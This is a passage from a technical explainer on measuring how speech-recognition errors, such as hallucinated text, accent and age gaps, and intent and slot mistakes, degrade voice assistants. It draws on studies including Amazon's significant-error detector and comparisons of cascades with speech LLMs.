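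Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, measured both rates directly on Dutch children aged 7 to 11 who read aloud in quiet conditions. The model they rated best, a version of Whisper they had trained further on about eight hours of children's speech, had a WER of 5.54 percent and made at least one error in 27.14 percent of 1,550 utterances. The second figure is not far below the 34 percent in the calculation, but the gap does not measure how much errors cluster, because the utterances varied in length. Both figures probably understate the error rates, because the same children may appear in the training and test recordings.

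When errors cluster, they spoil fewer requests, but the spoiled requests are concentrated among certain users and rooms. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, added increasing amounts of echo to recordings and gave them to Qwen2-Audio, a speech LLM. The overall error rate rose gradually, while the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of utterances exceed, rose faster. A team that reports only the average could miss a household where the assistant fails every day.

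### Counting errors by their effect

One alternative is to check only the slots. An annotator marks the slots in the reference transcript, and a program checks whether each one survived:

slot error rate = wrong or missing slots / slots in the reference transcript

The garage door request has one slot, the name of the door, so the slot error rate is 100 percent for the transcript with "garbage" and 0 percent for the one missing "the". *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user asks to send a package to "fifteen Oak Street", the assistant transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", and the package goes to the wrong house. One word in seven is wrong, so the WER is 14 percent. If the street number and the street name are the two slots, the slot error rate is 50 percent.

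This measure misses fatal errors outside the slots. Tay and colleagues mention "no I can" transcribed as "no I can't", which reverses the meaning without changing a name or number. Testers can catch more of these errors by also marking negations and action words. The measure can also be too strict, since it counts "winking blinking and nod" as a wrong title even if the catalogue search would have found the right song.

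Another approach measures the distance in meaning between the two transcripts. A sentence-embedding model, a neural network that represents sentences as lists of numbers, turns the transcripts into vectors u and v, and the distance between them is

d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A distance of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction, and the distance grows as the meanings diverge. The measure needs no marked slots, so a team can run it on thousands of requests. However, the distance does not account for which details the assistant needs. Two requests whose addresses differ only in "fifteen" and "fifty" may get a small distance because the other words are identical.

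The most direct method is to show a person both transcripts and ask whether the difference would make the assistant do the wrong thing. This takes too long for large volumes of requests, so a team at Amazon trained a language model to imitate the human judgements.

### Amazon's detector for significant errors

In *Significant ASR Error Detection for Conversational Voice Assistants*, Harvill, Khaziev and colleagues call a transcription error significant if annotators judge it extremely likely to cause a later failure. In one example, the recognizer turns "play the way i tend to be" into "play the way i tender he", which loses the song title. In another, it turns "turn all kitchen lights off" into "turn off kitchen lights off", but the request is still clear.

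The team started with about 94,000 de-identified Alexa sessions, each with the recognizer's transcript and a reference transcript. They worked as follows:

1. They measured the distance in meaning between each pair of transcripts with an embedding model called SimCSE.
2. They gave automatic labels to the clear cases: insignificant below a distance of 0.05 and significant above 0.20. These are weak labels, which are cheap but sometimes wrong.
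3. Annotators labelled 746 pairs drawn from all three ranges of distance. The team added 300 pairs with no difference, so that the model would learn to recognize correct transcripts.
4. A program aligned each pair and wrote a one-line explanation of the difference, such as that the recognizer misunderstood "beyonce's" as "beyond says".
5. They trained Falcon-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, to write the explanation and then a verdict. It learned first from the weak labels and then from the human ones.

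The human labels show where distance works and where it doesn't:

| Distance | Pairs labelled | Judged significant |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 138 | 17 (12%) |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 476 | 225 (47%) |
| Above 0.20 | 132 | 124 (94%) |

Distance is enough to classify most pairs when it is very small or very large, but in the middle range its accuracy is close to chance. The trained model helped most in that range, raising F1 for significant errors from 60 to 77. The next table gives the scores for significant errors over all the labelled pairs, as percentages. Each method classified only pairs held out of its training.

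| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier failure point isolation model | 84 | 33 | 47 |
| WER with a cut-off | 51 | 93 | 66 |
| Distance in meaning with a cut-off | 70 | 73 | 72 |
| Falcon-7B, trained in two stages | 85 | 80 | 82 |

Using WER flagged almost every significant error, but about half of the flags were false. The comparison with the failure point isolation model is uneven, because that model has to infer a recognition error from logs and dialogue, while Falcon-7B is given the correct transcript. A live assistant has no reference transcript, so the new detector cannot protect it, but developers can use the detector to compare recognizers and choose which errors to fix. Harvill and colleagues suggest that a larger recognizer could supply the reference, but the detector would then miss any mistake that both recognizers made.

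The model needed both kinds of label. Its F1 was 72 with weak labels alone, no better than the distance measure it had learned from, and 67 with human labels alone. Even the best version found only 8 of the 17 significant errors in the lowest distance range. These errors barely change the sentence but still spoil the request, so a team using the detector should have people check a sample of the pairs it labels harmless.

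Annotators judged 49 percent of the 746 pairs significant, but this is not the rate on Alexa, because the team sampled each range of distance separately. To estimate a real rate, testers can multiply the significant share in each range by the share of imperfect transcripts in that range, and add the results. If 60 percent of an assistant's imperfect transcripts fell in the lowest range, 30 percent in the middle and 10 percent in the highest, about 31 percent would contain a significant error at Harvill and colleagues' rates. The annotators judged the likely effect without running the assistant, so testers need to confirm any such estimate by checking actual replies.

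### Text that nobody spoke

When a recognizer substitutes one word for another, the wrong word usually sounds like the right one, as with "garbage" and "garage". Recognizers can also output fluent text that matches nothing in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. Hallucinated text is harder for later steps to repair because it contains no clue to what the user said.

Counting insertions does not separate hallucinations from other transcription errors. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) gives the example of a speaker who said "there are a lot of things about birds that still look like a dinosaur". The recognizer wrote "there are other things about her that look like a". A language model used as a judge classed this as a hallucination, but the alignment between the two texts contains only substitutions and deletions.

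In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) carried out an early large study of invented text in transcripts. They cut nearly 40 hours of interviews with people with aphasia and a control group into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. Because invented text tended to change between runs, they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the reference, then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. In one, the speaker trailed off after "Cinderella danced with the prince and", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" They classed 38 percent of the transcripts with invented text as harmful, some of them for violent or sexual content.

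The 1.4 percent figure is probably too low, because the method misses invented text that is identical in both runs. It also applies to an old version of Whisper. When the team repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text, and they attributed the drop to an update by OpenAI.

Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text when they ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and they concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The test was weak evidence for this, since they had selected segments on which Whisper failed, and other recognizers might invent text on different recordings.

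Tay and colleagues later found that they do. Their benchmark, WildASR, uses recordings of real people speaking English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, some of which the team degraded or cut short. They tested seven recognizers and reported a hallucination error rate alongside WER, to capture errors of meaning that WER can miss. The table gives their English results, in percent, for utterances of fewer than six words and for recordings that stop mid-sentence or mid-word.

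| Recognizer | Short: WER | Short: hallucination | Cut off: WER | Cut off: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 38.7 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 12.4 |
| Whisper Large V3 | 39.8 | 21.4 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.7 | 23.3 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
| Nova 2 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 13.5 | 7.8 |
| Scribe V1 | 57.2 | 38.5 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4 | 35.4 | 15.3 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9 | 27.3 | 10.6 | 6.7 |

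WER and hallucination rate rank the recognizers differently. On short utterances, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest WER, but Nova 2, Scribe V1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all hallucinate more. The WERs are high partly because one wrong word in a one-word command such as "stop" counts as a 100 percent error. Even so, human listeners had an average error rate of only 4.7 percent on samples from the benchmark, so most of the speech was intelligible. An assistant may also cut off a recording by stopping listening too early. Tay and colleagues warn that a recognizer could complete "delete" as "delete all".

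Pauses are another trigger. When the team put short bursts of steady noise between pieces of conversational English, the average WER of the seven recognizers rose from 19.9 to 87.6 percent. On read English, the same noise raised it only from 4.1 to 6.7 percent, so a test on read sentences would have missed most of the problem. Koenecke and colleagues had also found that Whisper invented text more often when more of the recording contained no voice.

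The extreme case is a recording with no speech, which an assistant may process after a false wake. WER is undefined for such a recording because N is 0, so testers instead measure the share of these recordings for which the recognizer produces any text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) studied how the type and length of a sound affect this rate. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that study's rate for Whisper large-v3 as 40.3 percent. But Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88 percent for the same model on their own test set. Because the two results differ so much, rates from different test sets cannot be used to rank recognizers.

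Speech recognizers other than Whisper also have this problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reports rates of 25.2 percent for both Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR and 29.3 percent for Funasr-ASR on a set of noise recordings.

### Who is misheard more often

A 2020 audit by Koenecke and colleagues found that commercial recognizers made more errors for Black than for white American speakers. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that such errors made African American users feel like outsiders. In transcripts that Mei and colleagues collected in October 2023, WER was still higher for African American than for white speakers after they allowed for age, education, background noise and several other factors.

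For people with aphasia, WER was 6 to 10 points higher than for the control group in all six services. Microsoft's recognizer had a WER of 17 percent for speakers with aphasia and 9 percent for the control group, and Rev AI's had 12 and 6 percent. WER also varied widely among people with aphasia. Across the services, it was 11.7 percent for anomic aphasia, a mild form, and 30.5 percent for global aphasia, the most severe. Whisper ranked third of the six services on the mild form and last on the severe one, so the best recognizer for one patient may be a poor choice for another. All six companies may have changed their recognizers since 2023.

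Tay and colleagues report newer figures for accents, age and childhood. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates among their seven recognizers. For Chinese, they count wrong characters instead of wrong words.

| Speakers | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| People with accents | 2.2–6.8% | 7.5–62.5% |
| Older adults | 0.2–2.9% | 18.6–52.6% |
| Children | 18.2–29.4% | 23.4–65.1% |

The English results for accents and older speakers look reassuring, but the "older" group includes speakers as young as 50. In Chinese, Qwen2-Audio had the lowest error rate for all three groups, probably because its training data covered more kinds of Chinese speech. A recognizer's results in one language therefore don't reliably predict its results in another.

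The speaker groups in WildASR differed in what they said and in their recordings, so their voices may not explain all of the gap. For children, Tay and colleagues tested whether the words were the cause by having a speech synthesizer read transcripts of the children's English speech in an imitation of a child's voice. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7 percent on the synthetic speech and 21.7 percent on the real children's speech. The words were therefore not hard to recognize, and the difficulty came from how real children speak, with hesitations and unsteady pronunciation, or from how they were recorded.

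Noisy recordings and reading mistakes can greatly increase the word error rate (WER). Lathouwers and colleagues' best model had a WER of 5.54 percent on quiet recordings but 70.37 percent on a second Dutch set. The second set was noisier, and the children in it were still learning to read and mostly read single words.

Mishearings that recur consistently are also a security problem, because third parties can learn to exploit them.

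### A checklist for a test set

A team can use this list to build its own test set or to judge a published one.

1. Record real speakers, including children, older adults, people with regional and foreign accents, and people with speech impairments. Report each group separately, and have the groups say some of the same requests so that different wording cannot explain a gap. Keep everyone in the test set out of the training data.
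2. Record in the rooms where people use the device, at realistic distances, with a television or an appliance running. In Tay and colleagues' simulation, moving the microphone 4 to 16 meters away raised WER on read English from 4.1 to 15.8 percent. Include pauses, cut-off requests and recordings with no speech.
3. Include rare surnames, song titles and device names, and mark them as slots. Report the slot error rate for rare and common names separately, since common names can hide failures on rare ones.
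4. Fix the rules for cleaning the text before the test. Then repeat the calculation with a second set of rules, and check whether the ranking of the recognizers changes.
5. Choose the sample size from the precision the team needs. If a share p of n independent requests contains a fatal error, the 95 percent margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 requests and a rate of 5 percent, this is 1.4 percentage points either way.
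6. Recruit more speakers before collecting more requests from each one. Requests from the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than independent ones. If each person makes m requests and the correlation between their results is r, divide n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 50 people, 20 requests each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 requests are worth about 345 independent ones, and the margin grows to 2.3 points.

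## Measuring the effect on intent classification

The intent classifier is usually the first component to interpret the transcript, so it is the first place where a transcription error can turn one request into another. Harvill and colleagues' annotators judged the likely effect of an error by reading transcripts. A tester with access to the classifier can measure the effect directly by running it on correct and faulty transcripts of the same requests.

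### The paired transcript test

The tester needs recordings, a reference transcript of each one, and the intent that a person has assigned to it. The test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the reference transcripts.
2. Run the recognizer on the recordings.
3. Run the same classifier, unchanged, on the recognizer's transcripts.
4. Compare the two results request by request.

The main result is the fall in accuracy between steps 1 and 3. The requests and the classifier stay the same, so only the change in transcripts can explain the fall.

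In *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding*, Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues (2023) ran this test with synthetic speech. They took 2,974 written requests from MASSIVE, a data set of voice assistant commands covering 60 intents. Two speech synthesizers, FastSpeech 2 and Tacotron 2, each read the requests aloud, and Whisper transcribed the audio. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model they had trained to recognize intents, classified 88 percent of the written requests correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82 percent on the transcripts of FastSpeech 2 and 84 percent on those of Tacotron 2.

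Here is how the individual requests changed with FastSpeech 2:

| Intent from the reference transcript | Intent from Whisper's transcript | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 176 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 36 |
| Any | The same | 2,746 |

The net fall in accuracy is (176 − 16) / 2,974, or 5.4 percentage points. This figure understates the damage because 16 accidental corrections offset 16 of the failures. It also excludes the 36 requests that moved from one wrong intent to another. Such changes can matter to a user, since one wrong intent may lead to an apology and another to an unwanted phone call.

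Pairing also makes the result more precise. If b requests go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, out of n independent requests, the 95 percent margin on the fall is about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The margin of error for Kubis and colleagues' figures is 0.9 points either way. It would be about 1.8 points if each kind of transcript came from a separate set of 2,974 requests.

Differences in formatting can distort the test. Whisper may write "10" where the reference has "ten", and this may change the classifier's output even though the word was recognized correctly. A missing period at the end of the sentence was among the 20 differences that Kubis and colleagues linked most strongly to changed results with Tacotron 2. Testers should therefore put both the recognized text and the reference transcripts in the format the classifier receives in the product.

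### Three ways to obtain the errors

Real recordings give the most realistic errors, but they are hard to collect. Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür point out that privacy concerns prevent large-scale collection, especially of what people say to assistants at home. Researchers often pay people to read prompts aloud instead. These recordings include real accents and room acoustics, but people reading a prompt rarely hesitate or change their minds halfway through, as they do when making up a request.

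Synthetic speech needs only text, so a team can turn any existing test set into audio. To check whether it is a fair substitute for human speech, Kubis and colleagues repeated their test with human recordings. They looked at requests that the classifier got right from the reference text but Whisper transcribed with errors. The classifier still got 86 percent of these right with human speech, and 83 and 86 percent with the two synthesizers. The researchers concluded that synthetic speech can substitute for recordings.

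That conclusion holds for the effect of each error, but not for the number of errors. The comparison leaves out every request that Whisper transcribed perfectly, and Whisper's WER was 16 percent on the human recordings and 11 to 12 percent on the synthetic ones. Testing with synthetic speech would therefore make the assistant look better than it is. The gap is probably much larger for children, since Tay and colleagues found far fewer errors on an imitation of a child's voice than on real children's speech.

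Synthesizers also make mistakes. An annotator listened to 236 synthetic requests with imperfect transcripts, and in 35 of them the audio was closer to Whisper's text than to the original. In those cases the synthesizer had apparently misread the request, and the test counted the error against Whisper.

The easiest way to simulate recognition errors is to delete, insert or replace words in the text at random. This lets a tester set the error rate exactly, which is useful because language models tolerate some noise in a transcript and different types of error affect them differently, as Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) found in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*. But random changes don't closely resemble real recognition errors, which tend to sound like the right words and to fall on rare names.

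Avila, Rezagholizadeh and Xing (2023), in *Multimodal Audio-textual Architecture for Robust Spoken Language Understanding*, trained a classifier on sentences with random word changes, then tested it on poor transcripts from a real recognizer. This training raised the classifier's F1 for intents by 9 points on the easiest data set, but only from 30.9 to 31.7 on the hardest. It did little to prepare the classifier for realistic errors in varied requests.

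### The propagation formula

A transcript is either clean, meaning that every word is right, or faulty. The wrong-intent rate for the whole system is therefore

(share of clean transcripts × intent error rate on them) + (share of faulty transcripts × intent error rate on them)

Suppose 1,000 people each make one request. The recognizer transcribes 800 requests perfectly, and the classifier gets 5 percent of those wrong, or 40. The other 200 transcripts contain errors, and the classifier gets 25 percent of them wrong, or 50. In total, 90 requests, or 9 percent, get the wrong intent.

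Multiplying the accuracies of the two steps overstates the system's error rate, because it assumes that every transcription error leads to a wrong intent. The classifier gets the right intent from 150 of the 200 faulty transcripts. With a recognizer that is right 80 percent of the time and a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time, multiplying gives an accuracy of 0.80 × 0.95 = 76 percent and an error rate of 24 percent. This is the propagation formula with 100 percent in place of 25 percent.

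The formula also helps to separate the recognizer's contribution from the classifier's. In the example, faulty transcripts account for 5 of the 9 percentage points, but better recognition would not remove all 5, because the classifier would still get some of those requests wrong from perfect text. The recognizer's contribution is

share of faulty transcripts × (intent error rate on them − intent error rate on the reference transcripts of the same requests)

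A recognizer might make errors in 20 percent of requests, and the intent classifier might mislabel 25 percent of those. If the classifier would mislabel only 5 percent of the same requests when given correct transcripts, recognition errors add 0.20 × (25 − 5) = 4 percentage points to the overall intent error rate. Measuring that 5 percent rate requires a paired test, which runs the classifier on both the recognizer's transcript and a correct transcript of each request. Comparing correctly recognized requests with misrecognized ones can overstate the effect of recognition errors, because long or unusually worded requests may be difficult for both the recognizer and the classifier.

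Each term in the formula can be calculated from the counts and ratios that Kubis and colleagues published for FastSpeech 2. About 39 percent of the transcripts differed from the reference. On those requests, the classifier was wrong 11 percent of the time with the reference text and 25 percent with Whisper's transcript. On the other 61 percent, it was wrong about 13 percent of the time. The formula gives 0.61 × 13 + 0.39 × 25, or about 18 percent wrong, which matches the measured accuracy of 82 percent. Multiplying the recognizer's accuracy by the classifier's would have predicted about 46 percent wrong. That estimate is too high partly because the count of faulty transcripts includes harmless differences such as "10" for "ten".

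Faulty transcripts lower accuracy far more when the test requires the whole command to be right. In *Modality Confidence Aware Training for Robust End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*, Kim, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested a small on-device model that uses both the audio and the recognizer's text. It got 84.4 percent of commands entirely right when the transcript was clean and 32.3 percent when it was faulty. (The column headings in their results seem to be reversed, since they write that most transcripts were correct.) There were about 61,000 clean transcripts and 14,000 faulty ones, so roughly 25 percent of all commands failed. Half of those failures were among the 19 percent of commands with faulty transcripts.

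### How one word changes the intent

A classifier typically computes a score s for each intent and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of intent i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ))

The classifier chooses the intent with the highest probability. The decision boundary between two intents is the set of inputs that give them equal scores, and a changed word can move a request across it.

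In a 2026 experiment described below, someone asked "is it going to rain on monday" against background voices, and Whisper transcribed it as "Is it going straight on Monday?" The language model that received this text treated it as a question about transport. A simplified classifier with invented numbers shows how that can happen. The classifier adds up a contribution from each word. "Rain" adds 3 to the weather score, and "going" adds 0.5 to the transport score, so weather leads by 2.5 and has a probability of 92 percent. If "rain" is replaced with "straight", which adds 3 to the transport score, transport leads by 3.5 and has a probability of 97 percent. Dropping "to" would not change the result, because that word contributes to neither score.

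The classifier in this example is more confident when it is wrong than when it was right. Its 97 percent is the probability that a person who said "going straight on Monday" was asking about transport, and that may be a perfectly good estimate. The assistant needs the probability given the audio, which is an average over the possible transcripts W:

P(intent | audio) = sum over W of P(intent | W) × P(W | audio)

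Suppose the recognizer gives "straight" a probability of 60 percent and "rain" 40 percent, and the intent classifier gives transport a probability of 97 percent for the first transcript and 8 percent for the second. The overall probability of transport is then 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.08, or about 61 percent. An assistant that confirms any intent below 80 percent would therefore check with the user. If the classifier receives only the top transcript, it gives transport 97 percent, and the assistant goes ahead without asking.

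Nonsense text can also get a confident label. The classifier's probabilities must add up to 100 percent across its intents, so it assigns even "sterilite on" to one of them unless developers include a "none of these" option.

The errors that change the result most are not always the most frequent. Kubis and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find which differences between the transcripts best predicted a changed result. Of the 20 differences most strongly linked to a change, between 14 and 16 were missing from the corresponding list of the 20 most frequent. One of those missing was "max" for "macs", which sound the same.

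### Intent errors and slot errors

A request can keep its intent and still fail because a slot, such as a song title, is wrong. If the recognizer garbles the title of a lullaby, the classifier can still identify a music request from the word "play". The classifier chooses from a fixed list of intents, and several words in the request may indicate the same one. A slot usually copies its words from the transcript, including any errors.

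Kubis and colleagues found that recognition errors affected slots much more than intents. The F1 for slots fell from 80 to 61 with both synthesizers, while intent accuracy fell by 4 or 5 points. With FastSpeech 2, faulty transcripts left 83 percent of previously correct intents unchanged, but only 40 percent of previously correct sets of slots. *Center for Artificial Intelligence Challenge on Conversational AI Correctness* describes a competition the same researchers ran in 2023 with commands in English, Spanish and Polish. Their baseline system got 94.5 percent of the intents right but only 68.2 percent of the complete commands.

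Slot scores depend on how strictly testers count a near miss. *SLURP* (Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who asks for a calendar entry for "brunch on Saturday morning with Aaronson". The system finds the event and the date, but labels "morning" as a date instead of a time of day and writes the name as "Aron's son". A strict count gives two correct slots, two wrong and two missing, for an F1 of 0.50.

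Bastianelli and colleagues proposed a more lenient measure called SLU-F1. It counts a slot as found if its label is right, then adds a penalty for the difference in wording, measured in both words and characters. "Aron's son" differs from "Aaronson" by four characters out of ten, and with a penalty of 0.4 the F1 rises to 0.68. That is reasonable for a name that a contact search could still match, but too lenient for an error such as "fifty" for "fifteen" in a street address, so testers should also report the strict score.

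### Four common data sets

Published results on intent classification come largely from four data sets.

| Data set | Contents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ATIS | Questions about air travel | Too easy to separate good systems |
| Snips | Home commands; only two of ten domains have recordings | Small; 1,660 close-range recordings in the lighting set |
| Fluent Speech Commands | 30,043 recordings of 248 sentences | Every test sentence also occurs in training |
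| SLURP | 72,277 recordings, 18 types of task | Volunteers read prompts aloud |

ATIS, the Air Travel Information System corpus, dates from around 1990. Tur, Hakkani-Tür and Heck noted in *What's Left to Be Understood in ATIS?* (2010) that error rates on it were already below 5 percent for both intents and slots. Béchet and Raymond reported in *Is ATIS Too Shallow to Go Deeper for Benchmarking Spoken Language Understanding* (2018) that it was still the main benchmark. According to *Benchmarking benchmarks*, the differences between systems on ATIS and Snips are often too small to be statistically significant, so a new record on either is weak evidence of a better classifier.

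*Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) describes the voice assistants that Snips, a company in Paris, built for small devices. Many papers use only the written requests from Snips, so a score on "Snips" may involve no speech. *Using Speech Synthesis to Train End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding Models* (2019) points out that each recording in the lighting set has a different sentence. A model therefore has to handle wording it was not trained on.

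The original test set of Fluent Speech Commands repeats sentences from the training set, which inflates accuracy. Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks*. A model that classified speech directly scored 99.1 percent on the original test. Its accuracy fell to 88.2 percent when they divided the data so that no test sentence occurred in training, and to 78.3 percent when they chose test sentences that shared few words and phrases with the training set.

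The original test speakers are also all native speakers of English. When Arora and colleagues ran Google's recognizer on the whole data set, its word error rate was 10.8 percent for native speakers and 27.8 percent for non-native speakers. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 94.2 percent when they tested it on a more representative group of speakers.

SLURP is the most useful of the four for measuring recognition errors, because its requests are varied and its speakers moved around in rooms furnished like a home or office. But Bastianelli and colleagues removed recordings that a recognizer could not align with the prompt. This removed botched recordings and probably some that were just hard to recognize, so results on SLURP may be slightly optimistic. At least one of two recognizers made no errors on nearly 60 percent of the recordings, and at least one got all the slot words right on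 about 73 percent.

### BERT and RoBERTa in 2023

Avila and colleagues ran the paired test on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers often trained as classifiers. They trained the classifiers only on reference transcripts, then tested them on transcripts from Google's recognizer, a service called Wit and CMU Sphinx. The table gives BERT's F1 scores for intents, and RoBERTa's were within 3 points.

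| Transcripts | Fluent Speech Commands | Snips | SLURP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100.0 | 98.3 | 86.4 |
| Google | 96.5 | 93.1 | 77.5 |
| Wit | 94.9 | 89.3 | 77.1 |
| CMU Sphinx | 50.1 | 53.4 | 30.9 |

With a commercial recognizer the loss was 4 to 9 points, and with Sphinx it was 45 to 56. Avila and colleagues wrote that poor transcripts "severely compromised" the two models. This is true of Sphinx, but the Google and Wit results are better evidence of how products of the time performed.

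They also replaced the reference transcripts with recognizer output a fifth at a time, and BERT's score fell in nearly equal steps. On SLURP with Sphinx, the score went from 86.4 to 76.1, 64.8, 53.0, 41.7 and 30.9. The propagation formula predicts a nearly straight line whenever testers mix two fixed sets of transcripts, because the result is a weighted average of the scores at the two ends. These results therefore don't show that intent errors rise steadily with WER.

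These results are now mainly of historical interest, since newer assistants use much larger models, but they provide a baseline for systems that skip the transcript. Avila and colleagues also trained a model that worked from speech alone. It scored 50.1 on SLURP, compared with 77.5 for BERT using Google's transcripts.

### A cascade and a speech LLM in noise

Three years later, the speech-only approach had caught up. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared how well a cascade and a speech LLM turn a spoken request into an intent and its slots. The cascade combined Whisper large-v3 with Qwen2.5, an open language model. The speech LLM was Qwen2.5-Omni, a related model that accepts audio. They tested both designs with language models of about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

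The researchers trained both systems on the same written requests, each paired with the correct output. In the speech LLM, they changed only the language model, not the parts that process audio. They then tested both systems on recordings instead of written requests. The comparison is fairly even because neither system was trained on spoken examples of the task.

The test requests came from Fluent Speech Commands, SLURP and a private set of 591 smart-home commands, for which the system had to choose one of 42 functions and fill in its details. Choi and colleagues mixed three to seven other voices into each recording, at signal-to-noise ratios from 15 decibels down to 0, where the speech and the noise are equally loud. They also gave each system the correct text, which shows how well it would do if it misheard nothing. Here are the main results for the larger models, in percent:

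| Test | System | Correct text | Clean speech | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands, whole command | Speech LLM | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.3 | 87.8 | 65.8 |
| | Cascade | 100.0 | 98.3 | 91.9 | 82.9 | 60.2 |
| SLURP, intent | Speech LLM | 91.6 | 86.0 | 74.9 | 59.5 | 33.3 |
| | Cascade | 91.2 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 50.7 | 26.1 |
| SLURP, slots (strict F1) | Speech LLM | 83.2 | 65.1 | 54.5 | 42.3 | 22.4 |
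| | Cascade | 83.9 | 59.8 | 51.1 | 39.6 | 20.7 |
| Private set, whole command | Speech LLM | 94.4 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 55.3 |
| | Cascade | 93.9 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 73.6 | 44.8 |

The two systems were almost equal on correct text, so the gaps in the other columns come mostly from how they handled the audio. The speech LLM was better at every noise level. For SLURP intents its advantage was about 2.5 decibels, meaning that at 5 decibels it did as well as the cascade would have done at roughly 7.5. It was still not usable in loud surroundings, since it got two-thirds of the SLURP intents wrong when speech and noise were equally loud.

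Some of the smaller gaps mean little. On clean speech in the private set, the speech LLM's 0.5-point lead comes from three commands. With the smaller models, the cascade was slightly ahead on that set until the noise reached 5 decibels, and the two designs scored almost the same on SLURP slots at every noise level. Under SLU-F1, which gives partial credit, the smaller cascade was ahead in all the noisy conditions. The perfect scores on the correct text of Fluent Speech Commands also mean little, because every test sentence appears in its training set.

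Choi and colleagues give four examples from the smaller models at 5 decibels, and in three of them a recognition error caused the cascade to fail. Besides the question about rain, Whisper turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the language model responded with a command to switch off an object called "feet". Whisper also turned "Turn off the screen brightness" into "turn off this room privately", and the language model switched off a privacy mode. The speech LLM got all three right. The privacy example is the most worrying, because the faulty text led to a valid command with a very different effect.

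In the fourth example, the speech LLM failed. A user asked to hear some rap music, Whisper transcribed the request correctly, and the cascade set the genre to "rap". The speech LLM correctly identified a request to play music but set the genre to "rock". This would pass a test of intent alone, but the user would get the wrong music.

The cause of that mistake is hard to establish because there is no transcript to check. The speech LLM may have misrecognized the word, or it may have represented the sound well enough to identify that the user had named a genre and then written the wrong one. If the model answers "rap" when a tester types the same request, the fault lies in how it handles the audio, but this test does not locate the error as precisely as a cascade's transcript would.

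The four examples illustrate types of failure and do not show how common each type is. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one family of models and trained each system only once. The result may depend on which systems were compared, since a recognizer adapted to background voices could help the cascade, and training on spoken examples could help the speech LLM. They also added the noise to finished recordings, whereas people in a noisy room usually raise their voices. The study is good evidence that, in noise, a speech LLM can identify intents better than a comparable cascade, but much weaker evidence that it will fill in the slots correctly.

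## Measuring the effect on selected and generated replies

An assistant can identify the right intent and still give a bad reply. In open conversation, the user may make a remark that has no intent to identify. The assistant then selects a reply from several candidates or has a language model write one, and a misheard word can lead to a bad reply either way.

### How a misheard word changes the reply

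A response selector scores each candidate reply by how well it fits the transcript and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose a user says "my grandmother has gone into a hospice", and the recognizer writes "hot spa" for "hospice". Two of the candidates are "I'm so sorry to hear that" and "That sounds relaxing!" The selector might score them 3 and 0 with the correct transcript, but 0.5 and 2.5 with the faulty one, so it would return the second reply. A filter that checks only the reply would not block it, because it contains no offensive words and is offensive only as an answer to what the user said.

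A system that selects its reply from a set of candidates can do no worse than the worst candidate, but a language model that writes its own reply has no such limit. It can answer a misheard question as fluently as the real one, and the answer may be true, in which case checking its facts won't reveal the error. Testers therefore have to compare the reply with what the user said, not with the transcript.

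The faulty transcript also stays in the conversation history, which the model receives again with each new turn. Suppose a user asks how long to boil beets, the recognizer writes "beef", and the assistant gives a time for beef. If the user then asks "should I peel them first?", the reply may be wrong even if the recognizer gets every word right. A tester who measures WER turn by turn would find no error in the second turn.

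### Amazon's 2020 study of open conversation

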